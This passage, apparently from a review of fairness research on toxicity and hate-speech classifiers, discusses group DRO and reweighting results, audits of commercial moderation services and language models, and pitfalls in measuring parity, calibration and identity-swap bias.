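Some of the gap under ordinary training may be an artefact of small groups. Surana sorted scores into 15 bins, so a group of 83 comments leaves only a few in many of them. If three comments each have exactly a 50% chance of being toxic, the share that is toxic will differ from 50% by 25 points on average, even with perfect scores. The 18,217 comments that mention no group have far less of this noise. The intervals also suggest that noise contributes to the gap. The one for "black" runs from 0.077 to 0.180 around an estimate of 0.085, and one would expect it to be lopsided like this if resampling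 added more noise of the same kind. Noise is a much less plausible explanation for a gap that tripled in the same 276 comments.

Group DRO removed the difference between groups by making its scores about equally wrong for everyone. None of its gaps differs significantly from zero, but the error for comments that mention no group rose from 0.010 to 0.118, and the overall error from 0.013 to 0.134. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports a similar result for images, where group DRO raised accuracy on a minority group but lowered the network's confidence and, in one case, its accuracy on the majority.

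It isn't clear that group DRO itself caused this. Surana had to reduce η from 0.01 to 0.001, and comments that mention no group still ended up with 83% of the weight. They are 91% of the data, so the method hardly favoured the smaller groups. The way batches were drawn may explain this. Surana trained on 16 comments at a time, and only about 6% of such batches would contain a comment about Jewish people. If a group's weight grows only when the group appears in a batch, the most common group's weight grows at nearly every step, whatever its loss. Drawing equally from all groups would prevent this, and Surana suggests oversampling the rare ones.

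Surana tried to correct the scores afterwards with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, but the best number for all three classifiers was 1.0, which leaves the scores unchanged. The direction of the errors may partly explain this for group DRO. Its scores for harmless comments mostly rose, and dividing logits moves scores towards or away from 0.5 rather than lowering them all. Subtracting a constant might have worked better.

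### Confident false alarms and abstention

With ordinary training, none of the harmless comments about white, Muslim, or gay and lesbian people scored above 0.99. With reweighting, 3.8%, 2.5% and 4.3% did, respectively, and with group DRO, 3.3%, 1.5% and 2.1% did. One of them was "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks". The numbers are small (4.3% is about four comments), but a site that automatically removes only comments scoring above 0.99 would start removing harmless comments about these groups after the fairness training.

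At a threshold of 0.5, better ranking didn't reliably make error rates more equal. The error rate for comments about white people was higher than for comments that mention no group, by 19.9 points with the ordinary classifier, 21.7 after reweighting and 20.5 after group DRO. Reweighting raised the difference for "black" from 16.7 to 22.8 points but lowered it for "gay or lesbian" from 16.5 to 12.6. Giving each group its own threshold did little to reduce the ordinary classifier's differences, and slightly increased the one for "Muslim".

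Many sites let human moderators decide on the comments that the classifier is least sure about. If moderators took the least certain 30%, the ordinary classifier's error rate on the rest would fall from 5.35% to 0.75%. The extra errors on comments about women and men would almost disappear, but comments about white people would still have an error rate 11.4 points higher, because the classifier is confident when it makes those errors and they never reach a moderator. With group DRO, the error rate on the remaining comments went up, because the classifier's confidence no longer indicated which predictions were right.

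Surana thinks reweighting is the more defensible of the two fairness methods. That seems reasonable for a site where moderators work down a ranked list. For a site that deletes high-scoring comments automatically, ordinary training may be safer than either method.

Surana also tested the ordinary classifier on a new source, social media posts from HateXplain, and its AUC dropped from 0.940 to 0.564. Part of the drop probably comes from the labels. Surana counted only hate speech as positive there, so merely offensive posts counted as negative, although a toxicity classifier should give them high scores.

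### The worst group in CivilComments

Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT on CivilComments-WILDS, the benchmark version of this dataset. Ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy on average but only 56.0% on the worst of the 16 combinations of identity and label. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 70.0%. IRM reached 66.3%, and CORAL, which penalizes differences in a network's internal features between groups, reached 65.6%. They attribute the gains from IRM and CORAL to their software sampling smaller groups more often, rather than to the methods' penalties. On the other nine WILDS datasets, which involve new sources such as hospitals or regions, the three methods generally did no better than ordinary training.

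Progress since then has been modest. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists published results for CivilComments. Simply drawing all groups equally often gives 72.0%, and the best earlier method listed gives 72.2%. The paper's own method reaches 78.7% with BERT. It splits the training comments by how closely each resembles others with the same label, treats the halves as two sources for IRM, and refits the last layer on validation data in which all groups are equally large. Much of the improvement seems to come from the refitting. In a shortened experiment, versions of the first stage differed by 10 points before refitting and by 0.3 points after.

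The other scores on that list come from the original papers, so the comparison isn't controlled. According to *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), researchers also use two versions of CivilComments, which makes a difference of a few points hard to interpret.

Larger language models don't necessarily do better. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, combined the outputs of eight open models of up to 24 billion parameters without training them on the task. Accuracy on the worst group was 56.8% with weights chosen in the ordinary way, 57.7% with group DRO and 59.7% with their own method. Overall accuracy was only about 70% to 72%, well below what a classifier would get by labelling every comment harmless. The models probably flag many comments that the human raters judged harmless.

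A low worst-group score can reflect false alarms as well as missed abuse. In a diagnostic run in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), the classifier had its lowest accuracy, 44.0%, on harmless comments that mention Black people, wrongly flagging more than half of them.

### Legal texts

All the successes so far come from data with a known link between group and label. *FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022) tests the same methods on court cases that nobody had arranged to contain such a link. Its four datasets cover the European Court of Human Rights, the highest courts of the United States and Switzerland, and criminal cases from several regions of China. The tasks include predicting whether a court will approve a request and how severe a crime was. *FairLex* compares groups by ten attributes, such as the applicant's gender and the language or region of the case.

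They measured disparity as the standard deviation of the groups' F1 scores. The counts below, taken from their results, show how often each method beat ordinary training of the same BERT-type model. V-REx penalises the variance of the groups' losses, and adversarial removal trains the network to hide the attribute from a second classifier.

| Method | Smaller disparity | Better worst group |
|---|---|---|
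| Equal sampling of groups | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Adversarial removal | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Group DRO | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| IRM | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| V-REx | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Many of the differences are tiny, and Chalkidis and colleagues see no pattern in them. Group DRO worked well when Swiss cases were grouped by language, raising the worst group's score from 65.0 to 69.9. When the same cases were grouped by area of law, it cut the disparity from 9.6 to 5.6, but the average score fell from 69.4 to 57.5 and the worst group's from 56.9 to 52.6. The areas became more equal because the classifier got worse at the easier ones. Adversarial removal halved the disparity between liberal and conservative US decisions, but the average score fell from 78.1 to 41.0.

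Chalkidis and colleagues attribute this result to their more realistic setting, in which groups and labels are both unbalanced and change over time, since they trained on older cases and tested on newer ones. Unlike in CivilComments, they grouped cases by attribute alone, without the label, so the methods could not directly break a link between attribute and label.

Another reason is that a group can do badly without being short of data. The smallest group had the lowest score for only four of the ten attributes. In the Swiss data, public law had the most training cases of any area and still scored lowest. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied this with medical images and Civil Comments by varying one group's share of a fixed-size training set from 0% to 100%. Some groups did equally well at either extreme, while one lost almost 10 points of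 accuracy when it was absent. The distance between groups in the pretrained model's internal representation predicted these effects better than a group's rarity or initial accuracy, neither of which was a reliable predictor.

Exact balance may not be necessary even where proportions matter. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, calculated the accuracy of an idealised classifier for thousands of mixtures of four groups. Perfect balance gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixtures gave at least 91.8%, including some far from balanced. A site planning to pay for more labelled comments about one group could first vary that group's share in the data it already has, to see whether the errors change.

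## Tests of moderation services and large language models

Many sites send each comment to a company's moderation service instead of training their own classifier. The service returns scores for categories such as hate or threats. Outsiders can send it test comments and check the scores, but they can't inspect the model or reweight its training data.

### Parity in four services

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI, Google Cloud and Clarifai. They divided Civil Comments into sets about gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation, and kept only comments with a single identity label. In each set they compared one majority group, such as men or heterosexual people, with all the other groups combined. They also collected 1,147 comments from political forums on Reddit to compare left-leaning comments with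 right-leaning ones.

Besides demographic parity, they measured conditional statistical parity, which compares the shares flagged only among comments that are alike in some relevant way. They used comments that a BERT-type model had judged negative about the group:

| share of negative comments flagged, minority − share of negative comments flagged, majority |

This is meant to stop a service from looking unfair merely because people write more hostile comments about one group. But it depends on the second model, which may also react to identity terms.

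Google's service came closest to parity on both measures, and OpenAI's was furthest from it. All four services had larger gaps for sexual orientation than for the other attributes. OpenAI's demographic parity difference was 0.132 for sexual orientation, 0.074 for gender, 0.051 for ethnicity and 0.033 for disability.

Differences in how often the comments are toxic explain only part of this. A service whose output always matched the human raters' labels would have a gap of about 0.05 between comments about homosexual and heterosexual people, and about 0.01 between comments about men and women. OpenAI's gaps are well above both, although the share of toxic comments may have been somewhat different among those with a single label.

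The main comparison used a threshold of 0.5. At 0.7, the lowest threshold recommended in Perspective's documentation, Perspective's results moved closer to parity and Google's moved further away. Achara and Chhabra left OpenAI's service out of this test because they used its verdict rather than its scores. They also found that rewording a comment could change a service's verdict.

### Close to parity, but not accurate

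Achara and Chhabra do not report accuracy for any service, and a service can have good parity without being accurate. For example, their baseline that flags comments at random has almost perfect parity but is useless for moderation. Google's results were close to this baseline's.

Google's service also flagged a much larger share of comments than the others. It scores 16 categories, some of which aren't necessarily related to safety, and Achara and Chhabra counted a comment as unsafe if any category reached 0.5. A service that flags at least 95% of the comments about every group can't have a parity gap above 5 points. Raising the threshold can reduce the share flagged and allow a larger gap, which may be why Google's gap grew. Perspective's gap probably shrank because it flagged so few comments at 0.7.

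Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, did measure accuracy. They sent more than five million queries to five services in 2024, including three of the four above. These are the results on 50,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic:

| Service | AUC | Harmless comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.974 | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Perspective | 0.972 | 3.3% | 20.9% |
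| OpenAI | 0.869 | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft | 0.817 | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google | 0.674 | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Google's service flagged 78% of all the comments, so it missed almost none that it should have flagged. Its AUC was also the lowest on each of the three other datasets, so a different threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. In one set of 400 machine-written statements about Jewish people, it flagged 385, although only half were hateful.

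The ranking of the other services depends on the dataset. These comments were relatively easy to classify, because Hartmann and colleagues kept only those that all annotators agreed on. Perspective may also have had an advantage, since Jigsaw released the collection. On HateXplain, OpenAI's AUC was 0.873 and Perspective's was 0.702. On ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements with mostly indirect hate, Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones. Its AUC there was 0.829, so a lower threshold would have caught many more of the hateful texts.

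### Identity swaps in the same services

Hartmann and colleagues also paired 34 terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones and swapped them in sentences. They made 25,738 sentence pairs from the templates of Dixon and colleagues and 9,190 from HateXplain. They kept the sign of each change in score.

Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores most, and did so in every service. On average, "gay" raised the score by 0.24, but the broader label "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05. Amazon did well in the table but had the strongest bias overall, against Muslims and Jews. Terms for Latinos mostly scored slightly lower than "white".

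OpenAI's service showed the least bias when identity terms were swapped, although it was the furthest from parity in the other audit. Both findings can be true because OpenAI's classifier might react more to the topics and arguments common in comments about gay people than to the word "gay" itself. Google's results also differed between the two tests. Its service had a very high false positive rate for texts about Muslims, but its results changed little when "Muslim" was swapped.

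The researchers read about 2,000 of the errors to find their causes, along with estimates of how much each word had contributed. Neutral sentences with an identity term made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives, 20% of Amazon's and 6% of Perspective's. Others were reclaimed slurs or replies that objected to hate. Between 8% and 15% of the missed texts referred to the group by a paraphrase or an unusual slur. A swap test built from ordinary identity terms can't detect that weakness.

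### Which versions still run

Much of this describes Perspective, which is about to close. Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service. Researchers will also lose a common measurement tool, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) examines that loss.

OpenAI lists text-moderation-007, the version that Achara and Chhabra tested, as deprecated. It now offers omni-moderation-latest, which accepts images as well as text. The first omni version dates from September 2024, after the queries for *Lost in Moderation*, so neither audit measured the fairness of the current model.

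OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes one attempt to reduce bias. The company filled templates with a real group, such as "Latino", to produce hateful examples, and with an object, such as "black blanket", to produce safe ones. In an earlier version of the model, 69,000 synthetic examples raised the average area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. This measure summarises precision across all thresholds. Such examples should help a model distinguish "black" as a colour from "black" as a group, but they don't directly train it to treat two groups alike. They also resemble the templates that auditors use, so good results on templates may not carry over fully to ordinary comments.

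### HELM and 56 older language models

Sites can also ask a general-purpose language model whether a comment is toxic. HELM, a benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2022, includes this as one of its many tasks. It tests robustness by altering the inputs, for instance by adding typing errors, and fairness by changing a text's dialect, gender terms or names. For each text, HELM scores a model on its worst result across all versions.

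Among the 2022 models, accuracy, robustness and fairness mostly rose together, although the most accurate model on a task wasn't always the most robust or the fairest. This is partly because of how the three are scored. A model gets no credit for giving the same wrong answer on the original text and its altered versions, so an inaccurate model can't score well on any of them.

Parity behaves quite differently, as a reuse of HELM's toxicity data shows. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, took the answers of 56 models to 2,000 unaltered prompts, half mentioning Black people and half white people. The models date from 2023 or earlier. Here are ten of them, with the parity gap in percentage points:

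| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 29.5% | 0.2 |
| GPT-3 davinci | 34.9% | 11.4 |
| LLaMA 7B | 43.8% | 44.0 |
| TNLG v2 530B | 48.7% | 0.3 |
| RedPajama base 3B | 53.8% | 76.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 65.5% | 10.7 |
| text-ada-001 | 70.6% | 0.0 |
| Falcon 7B Instruct | 71.2% | 2.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 72.0% | 23.1 |
| RedPajama Instruct 3B | 72.2% | 9.1 |

Only 29.4% of the comments were toxic, so answering "not toxic" every time gives an accuracy of 70.6%. Four models had exactly this accuracy and a gap of zero, presumably because they always gave that answer. Only six of the 56 models did better, by at most 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error for 2,000 prompts. Of the ten models with a gap below one point, eight had an accuracy between 69.2% and 70.6%. OPT 66B probably reached parity by labeling nearly everything toxic.

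The gap of 76 points is so large that race may not fully explain it. HELM's prompts can include worked examples, and if the prompts about Black and white people used different examples, that could have led a weak model to favour one answer.

Kher and colleagues use these data to study how to choose a model while comments are still arriving. Their method tries out different models, updates its estimates, and looks for the one with the highest value of

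accuracy − λ · parity gap − cost of a query

where λ says how much accuracy the user would give up for parity. The method finds good choices efficiently, but the formula itself is risky here. If all queries cost the same, the best choice at λ = 0 is RedPajama Instruct 3B. From about 0.13 it is Falcon 7B Instruct, and above 0.3 it is one of the four models that seem to flag nothing. Someone who would trade a third of a point of accuracy for one point of parity would therefore end up with no moderation at all.

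In one test, 16 small open models chose among 28 occupations for 30,000 biographies from *Bias in Bios*. Gemma 2 9B was the most accurate, at 74.6%. The model whose answers differed least between men and women was right only 28.7% of the time, less than the 30.0% it would have scored by always answering "professor".

### Current models and hatred of women

The four models that Wang and Song tested in September 2026 are far more accurate, and their remaining unfairness is narrower. Hy4 Preview and DeepSeek Flash missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups. Wang and Song also asked for a reason with each verdict. Hy4's explanations described "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike of a specific individual, but the version about trans people as targeting a group. Wang and Song searched the explanations for such contrasts and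 found them in 22 of the 30 sentence templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, and in 9 of the 16 where DeepSeek Flash missed it.

A model's stated reason may not be what produced its verdict, but the explanations point to a difficulty with the test. GLM and, in one setting, DeepSeek treated "I really am just going to murder that woman" as a threat against an individual, and many people would agree that it needn't express hatred of women. A threat against "that trans person" more strongly suggests a hateful motive. Some of these pairs may therefore be asymmetric counterfactuals, although HateCheck gives both versions the same label. This argument is much weaker for "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed.

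Changing the prompt did not reliably reduce these gaps. Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess of missed sentences about women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but neither change was statistically significant. For immigrants, Hy4's excess rose significantly, from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition mentions national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's output cited this omission as the reason for letting 13 more sentences through. A site that writes a policy into its prompt may thus weaken protection for any group the policy does not name.

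Other errors affected all groups alike. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 cases that quote hate speech to object to it. All four models also made the same mistake on 26 HateCheck cases, about ten times as many as independent errors would produce. In 24 of these, they flagged abuse such as "You are human garbage", which HateCheck counts as harmless because it attacks no protected group. Flagging these cases would be correct on a site that aims to remove all abuse.

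### Correcting a judgement at the time of use

Since few sites can retrain a large model, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, try to correct its judgements as it makes them. Their method, FairToT, replaces the group in a sentence with a blank, fills the blank with several groups, and asks the model how likely each version is to be implicit hate. It then calculates a risk:

R = 0.5 · S / 0.25 + 0.5 · E

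S is the variance of the scores across groups for this sentence. E measures how much each group's score relative to the blank version varies from sentence to sentence, averaged over the groups. If R is at least 0.35, the model receives a second prompt containing all the versions, with instructions to judge the meaning without regard to the group and to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average variance on tweets from extremist accounts fell from between 0.11 and 0.12 to about 0.0001. But the second prompt also tells the model to add −0.01, 0 and +0.01 to the scores in turn, so that they won't be identical. The variance of those three numbers is 0.000067, and most of the reported results are very close to it, so the experiment mainly shows that the model followed this instruction.

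Ren and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, and all their test sentences were implicit hate, so a model that scored every sentence near 0.5 would have done just as well on their test. The prompt's only condition is that the versions differ in the group they name, so it would also equalise scores for asymmetric counterfactuals, where changing the group can change the correct label. Logit pairing has the same weakness, but its training still uses the correct labels.

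The rule for when to correct a sentence is also doubtful. One of the paper's examples of bias has scores of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 for three groups, a variance of 0.006. With the values of E reported for GPT-3.5, R would be at most about 0.13, too low to trigger a correction. Even for a sentence with the average variance, R would stay below 0.35. Yet the variance nearly vanished in the experiment, which therefore seems to have corrected almost every sentence, not just the risky ones.

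### Testing a model that writes its verdict

Random variation between runs can hide the effect of a swap and can also undo a correction. When Ren and colleagues raised the temperature, which controls randomness, from 0 to 0.5, the variance remaining after correction rose from 0.00006 to 0.0065 for Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset but barely changed for GPT-3.5.

Wang and Song set the temperature to 0, but some randomness may remain, and a template counts as changed if even one of its seven verdicts differs. If each verdict had a 0.5% chance of flipping at random, about 3.4% of templates would change even without bias. The rates for GLM (2.2%) and MiniMax (0.9%) could therefore be noise. Random flips wouldn't keep happening mostly for women, however, so they can't easily explain the results for Hy4 and DeepSeek.

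Oliveira, Silva and Fontão (2025), in *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that adding a demographic cue to a text changed the sentiment label in 18% to 33% of cases, depending on which of three small models they used. They kept the temperature at 0.1 and fixed the random seed. But they included no neutral cue for comparison, so we can't tell how many of these changes were caused by the group mentioned and how many by adding words at all.

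The score is also harder to interpret. In Wang and Song's tests, each model generated a number for its own confidence. MiniMax's confidence was at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors, so sending only its uncertain verdicts to human moderators would catch few of those errors. GLM's confidence was a much better indicator of whether its verdict was correct.

A model may refuse to classify a comment instead of flagging or passing it, and the auditor has to decide how to count refusals. Suppose a model wrongly flags 4 of 100 harmless comments about each of two groups and refuses to classify another 6 about the first group. If the site removes the refused comments, the false positive rates are 10% for the first group and 4% for the second. If it publishes them, both rates are 4%. An audit that drops the refusals gets 4.3% and 4%, and so misses the disparity on a site that removes refused comments.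 Kher and colleagues excluded models that had missing answers, which reduced their list from 66 models to 56.

HateCheck has been public for years, so its sentences and labels could also be in the training data of any recent model. Memorised labels would make a model look fairer than it is, because all versions of a sentence have the same label. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the gap for women, which could be larger on unfamiliar sentences. Auditors can check for memorisation by rewriting the templates and testing whether accuracy drops or the gaps between groups widen.
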